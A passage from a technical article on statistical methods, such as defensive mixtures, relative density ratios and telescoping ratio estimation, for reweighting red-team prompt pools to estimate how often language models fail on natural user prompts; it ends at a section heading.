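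Mixing doesn't help with every kind of uneven weight either. In the three-kinds example, a natural share of 10% changes the weight of the ordinary question from 0.01 to 0.011. The limit of 10 has no effect, and the ordinary question still contributes most of the failure rate. That limit would be reassuring for an average near 1, but here it is 90,000 times the failure rate.

Dietrich and colleagues use the limit to derive an upper confidence bound. For $N$ independent draws from the mixture, let $\bar Z$ and $\hat V$ be the mean and sample variance of $w_L f$. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

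$$\mu \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{L}.$$

Unlike an ordinary standard error, this bound accounts for large weights that haven't appeared yet. But with 95% confidence, $L = 0.1$ and 10,000 prompts, its last term is 0.86%, so the bound can't go below 8,600 per million even if no prompt fails. Running the model on 10,000 natural prompts without a failure would give a bound of about 300 per million. In a simulation of cars braking, Dietrich and colleagues found that the gap between their bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for direct counting, so their bound can be tighter with a large enough sample. But it requires exact weights, which a red team doesn't have.

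### Defensive mixing on maths problems

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a defensive mixture to measure how often language models get easy maths problems wrong. They used nine word-problem templates, each with slots for names and numbers that give about 100,000 versions of the problem. In their natural distribution, every version is equally likely. A model fails if a majority vote over several attempts doesn't give the right answer.

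Kim and colleagues' search starts from the natural distribution and runs for ten rounds. In each round, it draws versions of the problem, keeps the ones that fail, and raises the probability of the names and numbers in them. They then mixed the learned distribution with the natural one, which made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the mixture. The table gives the factor by which this reduced the number of runs needed for a confidence interval of the same width, compared with sampling every version equally.

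| Model | Template | Votes | 10% natural | 30% natural | 50% natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6 | 16 | 156 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 24 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4 | 16 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Most of the savings were more than twofold, but the 156-fold saving was exceptional because 81% of the failures involved a single value, an area of 35, which the search could learn and draw often. More votes helped because they removed random mistakes and left the ones the model makes consistently. On template 4, where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and the failures were more spread out, the method saved almost nothing.

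The natural share mattered little. Raising it from 10% to 50% reduces the share of targeted prompts from 90% to 50%, a factor of 1.8, and the largest saving fell by a factor of 1.9. This is a good reason to use a large natural share, since it protects against missed failures and reduces the largest saving by less than a factor of two.

The savings would probably be smaller for anyone who doesn't already know the true rate. For each case, Kim and colleagues took the best results across many sample sizes and kept only settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate in at least 98 of 100 repetitions. They knew the true rate from a billion resampled answers. They also left out model-template pairs with too few failures to measure.

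More importantly, they could compute every weight exactly, because they had built both distributions from independent slots. With red-team prompts, we have to estimate the density ratio $w$ and compute $w_L = w/(Lw + 1 - L)$ from it. When $w$ is large, $w_L$ is close to $1/L$ and errors in $w$ barely change it. When $w$ is small, $w_L$ is about $w/(1-L)$, so a tenfold error in $w$ causes about a tenfold error in $w_L$. Mixing therefore limits the effect of these errors for natural prompts that the search would rarely produce, but not for red-team prompts that users rarely type. If a classifier separates the two sets completely, its regularisation penalty still determines how much the red-team prompts add to the estimate.

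### The relative density ratio

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, proposed estimating the ratio of $p$ to a mixture instead of $p/q$:

$$r_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha\,p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,q(x)}.$$

This is the defensive-mixture weight with $\alpha$ in place of $L$, and it can't exceed $1/\alpha$. Yamada and colleagues estimate it with a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on samples from $p$. They find the coefficients that minimise squared error by solving one system of linear equations. A larger $\alpha$ makes the ratio smoother and easier to estimate. In their examples with 300 samples from each distribution, the estimates generally improved as $\alpha$ increased.

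The bias depends on which prompts we weight. The weight $r_\alpha$ is correct for a sample that contains a share $\alpha$ of natural prompts. For red-team prompts alone, it is too low where $w$ is above 1 and too high where $w$ is below 1. All the weights in the three-kinds example are well below 1, so the estimate rises from 111 to 123 per million with $\alpha = 0.1$, and to 220 with $\alpha = 0.5$. We can undo the bias with $w = (1-\alpha)r_\alpha/(1-\alpha r_\alpha)$, but this magnifies errors when $r_\alpha$ is near its limit.

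Squared error is a bigger problem for a failure-only pool. If the true ratio for a red-team prompt is 0.0001, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻⁸, so the fit hardly distinguishes a weight of one in ten thousand from one in a billion. It can also return negative weights, because the equations don't rule them out. The relative ratio is better suited to comparing two ordinary sets of prompts, where most weights are neither tiny nor huge.

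### Weighting by topic or cluster

We can weight each prompt by a coarser feature than its full text, such as its topic, its cluster, or a few principal components of its embedding. For a topic $g$, the weight is $p(g)/q(g)$, the topic's share of natural use divided by its share of the pool. This is the average of the full-text weights within the topic, so it varies less than they do. With a few dozen topics, we can also estimate it by counting the prompts in each.

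The estimate now converges to

$$\sum_g p(g)\,q(\text{failure}\mid g) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_g p(g)\,p(\text{failure}\mid g).$$

The two agree if prompts on the same topic fail equally often in both sets. To transfer results from one dataset to another, Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026) similarly assume in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* that outcomes depend on the features in the same way in both. This assumption holds automatically when the feature is the full prompt and we run the same model with the same settings, but it may not hold for coarser features such as topic.

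The assumption is strong, as Yao and Tikhonov (2026) prove in *Post-stratified importance sampling*. Prompts with the same exact weight have the same average outcome under $p$ and $q$, whatever the outcome is. Grouping by any other feature ensures this for all outcomes only if the feature determines the weight. Topic doesn't, so grouping by topic must give the wrong average for some outcomes. It could still give the right average for a particular outcome if whatever the topic leaves out is unrelated to that outcome.

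Adversarial search makes it very unlikely that prompts within a topic fail at the same rate in the red team's pool as in natural use, because it selects prompts that fail. Suppose questions about medication make up 2% of natural use and fail 0.1% of the time, but the red team's medication questions fail 40% of the time. Weighting by topic would then attribute 8,000 failures per million natural prompts to medication questions, when the true number is 20. The estimate is 400 times too high, and a larger pool won't correct it.

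A pool that contains only failures gives an even worse result, because every topic in it has a failure rate of 100%. The estimate then equals the share of natural prompts that fall under any topic in the pool, so a red team that found one failure in every topic would get an estimated failure rate of 100%.

The worst cases of this error are easy to detect by running the model on 20 natural prompts per topic. If natural medication questions really failed 40% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 of them would be one in 27,000. Confirming that the rates match is much harder because it takes enough natural prompts to measure a rate of 0.1%, and with that many we could count the failures directly.

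Adding an outcome model doesn't remove the problem. Shi and colleagues predict the outcome from the features, average the predictions over the target data, then correct that average using weighted prediction errors from the labelled data. The remaining bias is the average product of the error in the weights and the error in the predictions, so it is small if either the weights or the predictions are accurate. But a model trained on the red team's medication questions would predict their 40% failure rate, and the correction wouldn't fix this because it would use errors measured on those same questions.

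Even without adversarial selection, the correction is hard to validate. Shi and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. They used earlier data to estimate how well a score trained on AI judgements would predict later human preferences. The estimated AUC was 0.848 with the correction (95% interval 0.814 to 0.881) and 0.797 without it. When they revealed the later preferences, two versions of the score had AUCs of 0.810 and 0.812, closer to the uncorrected estimate and just below the interval. They note that these AUCs measure slightly different quantities. In a second test, on income data, the correction raised the estimated AUC from 0.707 to 0.866, much closer to the revealed value of 0.855.

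### A case where coarser features worked

In *Fisher Random Walk*, Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025) used coarse features to transfer comparisons between language models from one exam subject to another. They asked five models to answer 100 multiple-choice questions per subject and had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each pair. They then tried to use only the comparisons on clinical-knowledge questions to predict which models would do significantly better in college medicine.

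They reduced the 256-dimensional question embeddings to six principal components, a number they chose by cross-validation, and then estimated the weights with the method of Yamada and colleagues. The reweighted results closely matched the results on the actual college-medicine questions, while the unweighted results were noticeably different. With medical genetics as the target, the reweighted results did not match. This was probably because the clinical-knowledge questions overlapped much less with medical genetics than with college medicine, as a plot of the embeddings showed.

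This is only one success and one failure, judged by comparing charts of p-values. It is still a useful contrast with red teaming, because nobody had selected the clinical questions to make one model beat another, so we could expect similar questions to give similar results in both subjects. Six components would not be enough for a red-team pool in which two medication questions have nearly the same embedding but only one contains the wording that makes the model fail.

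Word counts retain more of the wording. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) choose training documents that resemble a target collection. They assign each word and pair of adjacent words to one of 10,000 buckets using a hash function, then model each collection by how often each bucket occurs. The log weight of a document is

$$\ln w(x) = \sum_b n_b(x)\,\ln\frac{p_b}{q_b},$$

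where $n_b(x)$ is the number of items from the document in bucket $b$, and $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the bucket's frequencies in the two collections. This is cheap and doesn't require a neural classifier. But small differences per item still add up over a long prompt, as they do with token probabilities. Choosing training documents mainly requires getting their order right, whereas a failure-only pool requires the weights themselves.

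### Choosing a repair

The choice of repair depends on the gap between the pool and natural failures. If a log contains a few dozen known failures, we can estimate this gap from the AUC of a classifier that separates them from the pool. The classifier uses the full text of each prompt because coarser features would hide part of the gap. The thresholds below assume normally distributed log weights and a pool of about 1,000 prompts, so they are only rough guides.

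| AUC | Approximate gap | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.76 | Under 0.5 nats | Use the plain weights |
| 0.76 to 0.92 | 0.5 to 2 nats | Apply Pareto smoothing if $\hat k$ is below 0.7, and give the unsmoothed estimate too |
| 0.92 to 0.98 | 2 to 4.5 nats | Add natural prompts, with a share of 30% to 50% |
| Above 0.98 | Over 4.5 nats | Don't rely on any of these repairs |

When there are no known failures to measure the gap with, a defensive mixture is the safest choice, because its natural prompts also give a direct failure count to compare with the weighted estimate. Clipping is best kept for checking sensitivity. If doubling the cap nearly doubles the estimate, the cap is determining the result. Weighting by topic doesn't belong in the table, since a low AUC can't show that prompts on the same topic fail equally often.

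## Telescoping: estimating a large ratio as a product of small ones

A classifier that separates natural prompts from red-team prompts almost perfectly gives a poor estimate of their density ratio. Rhodes and colleagues proposed telescoping ratio estimation (TRE) to solve this problem. TRE puts intermediate datasets between the two sets and trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair. Neighbouring datasets are harder to tell apart than the original two, and the ratio between them is smaller. Multiplying the estimates of these smaller ratios gives an estimate of the original ratio.

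### The algorithm

Write $p_0$ for the natural distribution $p$ and $p_m$ for the red-team distribution $q$. The distributions between them, $p_1$ to $p_{m-1}$, are the waymark distributions. Then

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}.$$

Each waymark density appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. We never need a formula for the waymark densities, only samples from them. The method has four steps:

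1. Represent every example as a vector, and draw random pairs of one natural example $x_0$ and one red-team example $x_m$.
2. Blend each pair to make one example for each waymark dataset. For continuous data, the blend is $x_k = \sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\,x_0 + \alpha_k x_m$, where $\alpha_k$ rises from 0 to 1. For discrete data, cut both vectors into $m$ pieces and take the first $k$ pieces from $x_m$ and the rest from $x_0$.
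3. Train $m$ classifiers, one for each neighbouring pair of datasets, with the logistic loss.
4. Run all $m$ classifiers on each red-team example and add up the log ratios. The sum is the log weight.

At $\alpha_k = 0.6$, for example, the blend is $0.8x_0 + 0.6x_m$. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so if both sets have the same variance, every waymark has it too. An ordinary average of the two vectors would have half the variance, and a classifier could recognise a waymark by its narrower spread. Embeddings are easy to blend this way, but the result isn't a prompt, so text waymarks need another construction.

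The classifiers share most of their parameters in one neural network, the body, which turns each example into a list of features, with small adjustments for each classifier. Each classifier has its own head, a linear or quadratic function that turns the features into a log ratio. Rhodes and colleagues train all the parameters together by minimising the unweighted average of the $m$ logistic losses.

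### Why smaller steps help

Two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and means a distance $d$ apart have a KL divergence of $d^2/2$. A gap of 40 nats therefore corresponds to a distance of 8.9. If we split this distance into ten equal steps, neighbouring distributions are 0.89 apart and the gap between them is 0.4 nats. Dividing the distance by ten divides the gap by a hundred. The formula from the overlap check, $\Phi(\sqrt{D})$, gives the best possible AUC for each classifier:

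| Steps | Gap per step (nats) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.62 |

When the sets are separable, multiplying all the logits by four lowers the loss slightly. When they overlap enough that the AUC is 0.74, the same change raises the loss, because the classifier makes many mistakes and the larger logits make it far too confident about them. Overlapping sets therefore determine the size of the logits as well as their order.

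Ten gaps of 0.4 nats add up to only 4 nats because each gap is an average over its own classifier's data. On a typical natural example, the ten classifiers' log ratios are 0.4, 1.2, 2.0 and so on up to 7.6, which add up to 40 nats.

### The original experiments

Rhodes and colleagues first tested TRE, with three waymarks, on the one-dimensional problem where a single classifier had failed. With 100 samples, TRE estimated the coefficient more accurately than the single classifier did with 100,000.

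Most of their other tests measure mutual information, which is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is a convenient benchmark because researchers can construct variables with known mutual information. For correlated Gaussians, a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while TRE was accurate up to 80 nats with 320-dimensional data.

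They also tested TRE on discrete data. Each example was a pair of image grids with up to nine handwritten characters from different alphabets. For each character in the first grid, the second contained the next letter of its alphabet. The waymarks replaced one character at a time. TRE recovered the mutual information up to about 35 nats, while the single classifier gave estimates well below the true value.

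A linear classifier was then used to identify the characters from the features the networks had learned. As the number of characters rose from four to nine, its accuracy fell by 20% to 60% with single-ratio methods and by about 3% with TRE. This is good evidence that TRE learns useful features, but a classifier can identify characters correctly from those features even if the estimated ratio is wrong.

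The last test used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Rhodes and colleagues estimated the ratio of the images' density to the known density of artificial noise, then multiplied that ratio by the noise density to get a density for the images. They scored this in bits per pixel, where lower is supposed to be better. With Gaussian noise, a single classifier scored 1.96 and TRE scored 1.39. With noise from a neural network that imitated the digits well, both scored 1.09, so TRE made no difference when the gap was small.

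Rhodes and colleagues found that varying the number of waymarks from 5 to 30 changed the MNIST score by at most 0.03 bits per pixel, which they considered minor. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 0.03 bits per pixel is 16 nats per image, or a factor of 12 million in the ratio. Blending the pixels directly, instead of a transformed version of the image, worsened the score by about 0.10 bits per pixel, or 54 nats per image.

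A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Rhodes and colleagues asked when it matters whether a ratio is estimated as 10¹² instead of 10¹⁰. It may not matter for many uses of density ratios, but it does for a failure-only pool, because the estimated failure rate would be wrong by the same factor of 100.

### How errors add up

The log ratios add, so their errors do too. Suppose we use ten steps and each log ratio is off by 0.3 nats. If the errors are independent, the total error is typically $0.3\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ nats, and the weight is off by a factor of about 2.6. If all ten errors have the same sign, the total is 3 nats, and the weight is off by a factor of about 20.

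The classifiers' errors are quite likely to be in the same direction, because regularisation shrinks every log ratio towards zero. If each classifier's log ratios are 10% too small, a true log weight of −40 becomes −36, and the weight is 55 times too high. The same classifiers score every prompt in the pool, so adding more prompts doesn't average out these errors.

The same NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that more waymarks should reduce the error of each ratio but increase the number of ratios, so the total error could rise or fall. Another reviewer thought that choosing good waymarks would depend heavily on experimentation and experience. Rhodes and colleagues searched over the number of waymarks and their spacing. Such a search is harder with real prompts because there is no known ratio to compare the results with.

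To check whether the weights depend on the choice of waymarks, we can repeat the whole procedure with, say, 5, 10 and 20 steps and compare the log weights of the red-team prompts. If they differ by several nats, the weights do depend on that choice. Agreement is less conclusive, since all three versions may make the same mistake. We can't choose the number of waymarks by the lowest average loss, because smaller steps make every classifier's task harder and so raise the loss even if the estimated ratio improves.

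### Using classifiers far from their training data

TRE trains each classifier on two neighbouring datasets but evaluates all of them on the same prompt. In reweighting, that prompt is a red-team prompt, so the classifier that compares natural prompts with the nearest waymark has to score prompts far from its training data.

In the Gaussian case, this classifier should give a log ratio of −7.6 for a typical red-team example, but hardly any example in its training data has a log ratio beyond ±3. If its output levelled off at −3, the weight would be about 100 times too high, even if the other nine classifiers were perfect.

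Even a classifier of the right form becomes less accurate at this distance. The true log ratio in the example is a straight line, and by a rough calculation, logistic regression on 1,000 examples from each dataset estimates its slope to within about 6%. For a typical red-team example, the resulting error is about 0.05 nats for the classifier nearest the red-team data and about 0.5 nats for the one nearest the natural data. A neural network isn't limited to straight lines, so its error could be much larger.

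Rhodes and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch but didn't find it to be a problem in their experiments. They speculated that the shared body helps because it learns from all the waymarks, and they thought the issue needed more analysis.

Srivastava and colleagues, including all three inventors of TRE, later showed that the mismatch can make the estimate very inaccurate. They used the same two narrow Gaussians, centred on −1 and 1, with three waymarks between them. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on samples from its own training data, but on samples from the two original distributions the classifiers were often far off, and so was their product.

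In a larger test with 28 waymarks and a true gap of 356 nats, TRE estimated 208 nats. On the character grids, Srivastava and colleagues got accuracies of 91% with four characters and 85% with nine, while Rhodes and colleagues had reported above 97% in the original experiments. Srivastava and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two groups share members, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. The results may be sensitive to training details.

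Amalanshu and colleagues describe a worse version of the problem, in which the examples to score come from a third distribution far from both original ones. This could easily happen if we train on old search runs and then weight prompts from a new attack, because those prompts may be far from the old pool, the natural log and every waymark between them.

A quick check is to plot each classifier's log ratios for the red-team prompts next to its log ratios for its own training data. If the two sets barely overlap, the weight depends on how the classifier extrapolates, which its held-out AUC doesn't measure.

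### Training one classifier on all the datasets

Srivastava and colleagues propose replacing the chain of classifiers with a single one that has to say which of all the datasets an example came from. They call this multinomial logistic regression density ratio estimation (MDRE). With class 1 for natural prompts, class 2 for red-team prompts and $K$ further classes for auxiliary distributions, the model is

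$$P(\text{class } c\mid x) = \frac{\pi_c\,e^{h_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+2}\pi_j\,e^{h_j(x)}},$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of the training data in class $c$ and $h_c(x)$ is the score that the model learns for that class. For an ideal classifier, this probability is $\pi_c\,p_c(x)$ divided by the sum of the same product over all classes. Dividing the probability of class 1 by that of class 2 cancels the sum, which leaves

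$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = h_1(x) - h_2(x).$$

The model already includes the class shares, so we don't need to correct for unequal set sizes afterwards. More importantly, the classifier trains on red-team prompts, natural prompts and prompts in between, so the red-team prompts it scores no longer fall outside its training data.

This guarantee holds wherever at least one of the distributions has non-zero probability, but only for an ideal classifier with unlimited data. In practice, $h_1(x)$ must still reflect how rare a red-team prompt is among natural prompts, even though the log of natural prompts contains nothing like it. The auxiliary data help by connecting the natural and red-team regions.

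The auxiliary distributions must give non-zero probability to everything that $p$ or $q$ can produce, and their samples must overlap with samples from both. A Gaussian always meets the first condition, but it may almost never produce an example near a distant $p$ or $q$. Unlike TRE's waymarks, the auxiliary distributions don't have to form a chain, and one broad distribution can be enough.

The best auxiliary distribution depends on how $p$ and $q$ differ. If their means are far apart, Srivastava and colleagues recommend a distribution with heavy tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, which often produces values far from its centre. This doesn't work if $p$ and $q$ have the same mean but very different widths. The auxiliary samples must then concentrate around the narrow distribution and still overlap with the wide one. Blending samples from the two achieves this.

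To choose $K$, Srivastava and colleagues look at the classifier's test accuracy on every class. If accuracy is above 95% for all classes, the task is so easy that the density chasm may return. Estimates also tend to be poor when accuracy is below 50% for all classes. These limits come from their experiments, not from theory.

The next table shows their main results. The gap is the KL divergence in nats. Each method estimates it by averaging its log ratios over samples from $p$.

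| Data | True gap | Single classifier | TRE | MDRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, further apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, same means | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 160 dimensions, same means | 40 | 21 | 34 | 39 |
| 160 dimensions, different means | 136 | 25 | 69 | 134 |
| 320 dimensions, same means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
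| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The single classifier's estimate never exceeded 29 nats, whatever the true gap. TRE did fairly well in 160 and 320 dimensions when the means were the same, but recovered only a third to a half of the gap when they differed. Red-team prompts differ from natural ones in length, topic and wording, so the rows with different means are probably more relevant to red teaming.

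MDRE was much closer to the truth in almost every row, but its errors are large for reweighting. The smallest error in the table is 1.2 nats, a factor of 3.3, and the largest is 23 nats. These are errors in an average over samples from $p$, and individual weights can be further off. Reweighting a failure-only pool also requires the ratio at samples from $q$, which a KL estimate doesn't test.

The table uses only Gaussian data, and the scores $h_c$ were quadratic functions, which fit such data exactly, in every column except the single-classifier and TRE ones. TRE had the same advantage in the Gaussian tests of Rhodes and colleagues. Srivastava and colleagues therefore kept the quadratic scores and tried data with heavier tails. MDRE estimated 49 nats when the true gap was 51, and 114 when it was 103. This is encouraging, although heavier tails are a mild departure from the model compared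 with natural language.

They also expressed uncertainty by sampling many sets of parameters consistent with the data, instead of finding one best set, and looking at how much the log ratios varied. The variation was smallest between the centres of $p$ and $q$ and grew further out. The same approach would give each red-team prompt a range of weights, but it assumes that the form of the model is right.

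MDRE has no proven limit on its error for a finite sample, and Srivastava and colleagues say the choice of auxiliary distributions significantly affects the method.

### From steps to a continuous path

TRE becomes more expensive with each waymark because it needs another classifier. In *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021) avoid this by making the steps infinitely small. Their method, DRE-∞, uses a continuous path of distributions $p_t$ that starts at the natural distribution when $t=0$ and ends at the red-team distribution when $t=1$. The log ratio between $p_t$ and its neighbour a tiny step later is proportional to the time score, $\partial_t \ln p_t(x)$, which is how fast the log probability of $x$ changes along the path. Adding up all the steps gives an integral:

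$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = -\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\ln p_t(x)\,dt.$$

One neural network takes both $x$ and $t$ as input and learns the time score at every point on the path. The true time score is unknown, but integration by parts turns the squared error into a loss that requires only samples. A standard numerical solver then computes the integral.

Choi and colleagues tested DRE-∞ on two-dimensional Gaussians with a gap of 16 nats. TRE improved as the number of waymarks rose from four to nine, and DRE-∞ did better still. On the correlated Gaussians, DRE-∞ matched the true mutual information in up to 320 dimensions, where the true value is about 80 nats. They note that training takes longer as the distributions move apart.

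A continuous path doesn't remove the mismatch between training and use. The integral keeps $x$ fixed while $t$ varies, so for a red-team prompt the network has to estimate the time score near $t=0$, where the training data look like natural prompts. Choi and colleagues offer an alternative that moves $x$ along with $t$, so that the network is mostly evaluated at points similar to its training data. This method had the lowest error in the two-dimensional test, but it adds a term to the calculation, the difference in log probability between the start and end of the route under one of the two original distributions. That term is easy to compute when the distribution is a known Gaussian. We know neither distribution for prompts, so we would again have to estimate how probable a red-team prompt is in natural use.

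Later methods mostly change how the network trains or which path it follows. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) makes the training target easier to compute. If we fix one endpoint of the path, the blended examples follow a simple Gaussian distribution with a known time score. The network learns to predict these known scores, and its best prediction is their average, which is the time score we want. On MNIST, a training step took 58 milliseconds, compared with 347 for DRE-∞. On the correlated Gaussians in 320 dimensions, both methods eventually reached the right answer, but the new method did so much sooner.

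Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error, which has two parts. The first comes from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. The second is the average error of the time score over the whole path, measured on examples from the target distribution at every $t$, whereas training uses examples from $p_t$. The bound gets smaller with more data if the network can represent the true time score exactly, which is a strong assumption for text.

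In *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) consider distributions whose supports hardly overlap. They add random noise to the blends so that the waymarks cover more space, and a little noise to the original examples to stop the time score from growing without limit near the end of the path. They also pair similar examples before blending them. In tests with up to 120 dimensions, their estimates reached the true mutual information sooner than DRE-∞'s and fluctuated less.

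They prove that the extra noise changes the ratio by an amount that shrinks as the noise shrinks. This is reassuring when the ratio is near 1, but when the true weight is one in a million, a tiny absolute change can make it many times too large.

*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the whole integral in one step, without a numerical solver, while *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) focuses on choosing the path. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) argues that TRE with only a few steps does not fully close the density chasm.

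Another approach uses an invertible neural network to map both sets into a shared feature space before training the classifier. Srivastava and colleagues point out that an invertible map leaves the density ratio unchanged, so it can't bring the distributions closer together. In their test, this method estimated a gap of 15 nats when the true gap was 200.

### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

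Most of these methods report a score on MNIST with Gaussian noise:

| Method | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|
| Single classifier | 1.96 |
| TRE | 1.39 |
| DRE-∞ | 1.33 |
| DRE-∞, as rerun by Yu and colleagues | 1.30 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.293 |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.26 |

The score has improved steadily, but the estimates in the table differ widely. The difference between 1.39 and 1.26 is about 70 nats per image. Nobody knows the true density of handwritten digits, so we can't tell which estimate is closest.

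A lower score isn't necessarily better. A method that makes every ratio too large by the same factor gets a lower score because it assigns the images too high a density. Yu and colleagues warn that the score is invalid when the estimated density doesn't add up to 1. Researchers often correct for this by estimating the total separately, but when Yu and colleagues did so, the logarithm of the total ranged from −1,100 to 650 depending on one setting. Reweighting a failure-only pool requires this overall scale to be right.

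The Gaussian tests have known answers, but they suit the models unusually well, as the quadratic classifiers show. The character grids are the only discrete data in these experiments, and each grid has at most nine independent characters, whereas a prompt can have hundreds of tokens that depend on one another. The continuous-path methods also need data that we can blend smoothly, so applying them to prompts means estimating the density ratio over their embeddings.

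For a more relevant test, we could sample prompts from two language models and compute the true ratio from their token probabilities. If a method can't recover the ratio between two models a known 20 nats apart, we would have little reason to trust it on a red-team pool. Success would be only moderate evidence that the method works on such a pool, since text from two language models may be easier to compare than jailbreaks and user messages.

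One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked how telescoping can get around the limit of $\ln N$ nats that McAllester and Stratos proved. The limit applies only to guarantees that hold for every possible distribution, and telescoping offers no such guarantee. It makes its waymarks from the same two sets of samples, so they add no information about how often users send a given red-team prompt. When TRE recovers 80 nats, it is because the classifiers' assumptions about the data happen to be right. According to *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, all these bridging methods need samples from both distributions, so none of them can do without a log of natural use.

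### Better ratios, equally uneven weights

Telescoping improves the estimate of each weight but leaves the true weights as uneven as before. In the example with three kinds of prompt, every weight was exact, and 100 draws could still easily miss the ordinary question that accounts for most of the failure rate.

This matters most at the large gaps for which telescoping was designed. Under Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, a pool of 1,000 prompts is too small for gaps above about 7 nats, even with exact weights. In experiments by Rhodes and colleagues, by contrast, a single classifier usually worked up to about 20 nats. If the gap between natural failures and the pool is 40 nats, the pool would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ prompts under the rule, so telescoping could at best produce accurate weights that are useless for estimating the failure rate.

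Telescoping helps more when the pool covers natural failures well but looks nothing like natural use as a whole. In the three-kinds example, a classifier could separate the pool from natural prompts almost perfectly, but the gap between the pool and natural failures is small enough that a pool of realistic size would suffice. A single classifier could easily get the weights wrong here, even though accurate weights would be useful.

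Even then, the natural log has to contain enough relevant prompts. The ordinary question appears once in 10,000 natural prompts and the role-play once in 100,000, so a log of 10,000 prompts would contain the question about once and probably not the role-play. Waymarks can't fix this, so the weights would depend on how well the classifiers generalise from similar text.

An accurate ratio can also make the diagnostics look worse. Leong's weights, for example, collapsed to a clipping floor. If telescoping recovered the real differences between such weights, the effective sample size would fall, and the lower number would be the right one to act on.

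## Building intermediate distributions for text

Telescoping needs datasets that lie between natural and red-team prompts. Blending the embeddings of two prompts doesn't produce a prompt, and there is no other obvious way to construct one halfway between them.

No published study appears to test telescoping between red-team and natural prompts. The closest work covers images, character grids and language-model outputs. The ladders below that use masking, paraphrasing or graded searches are therefore proposals.

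The table gives an invented example of what each method might produce about halfway between two prompts. The first is "Pretend you are a pirate selling stain remover", a harmless stand-in for a role-play jailbreak, and the second is a natural prompt, "How do I get wine out of carpet?" The last two methods generate new prompts instead of editing existing ones. A method has an explicit density if we can calculate the probability of any prompt.

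| Method | Possible halfway prompt | Explicit density |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing | Pretend you are a wine out of carpet? | No |
| Masking and refilling | Say you are a student selling old textbooks. | No |
| Staged paraphrase | Imagine you sell stain remover. Which one works best? | No |
| Graded search | You clean carpets. What gets wine out? | Not usually |
| Next-token interpolation | You are a cleaner. How do I remove wine? | Yes |

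### Splicing tokens by position

The discrete version of TRE takes the first part of each intermediate example from one set and the rest from the other. Rhodes and colleagues consider TRE especially promising for language because it works on discrete data. But the characters in their grids were independent, so any combination was as valid as any other. Words depend on their neighbours, so splicing two prompts produces unnatural phrases where they join, such as "a wine" in the table.

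We can calculate what the seam does. Suppose we pair prompts at random and replace one token at a time, starting from the left. The ratio between the waymark with $k$ red-team tokens and the next one is

$$\frac{p_k(x)}{p_{k+1}(x)} = \frac{p(x_{k+1}\mid \text{later tokens})}{q(x_{k+1}\mid \text{earlier tokens})}.$$

In the data for waymark $k$, token $k+1$ comes from a natural prompt and fits the text after it, but the text before it comes from an unrelated red-team prompt. If a token has a negative log-probability of 3 nats when it fits its context and 10 when it doesn't, the gap between neighbouring waymarks is about 7 nats. The formula from the overlap check then gives an AUC of 0.996.

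This happens even when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The true log ratio is then zero for every prompt, but a ladder for 100-token prompts would still have nearly a hundred steps of about 7 nats each. We would add up the errors of nearly a hundred classifiers to estimate a log ratio of zero. A real red-team prompt also has no seam where two texts were joined, so most of the classifiers would be scoring text unlike anything in their training data.

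Prompts of different lengths are another problem, since there is no obvious way to splice a 10-token question into a 300-token role-play. Cutting at sentence boundaries would leave fewer and less abrupt breaks in the text, but many natural prompts are only one sentence long.

Chen and colleagues add noise to their waymarks, which only works for continuous data. The nearest equivalent for text is to replace some tokens at random, preferably with tokens that fit the context.

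### Masking and paraphrasing

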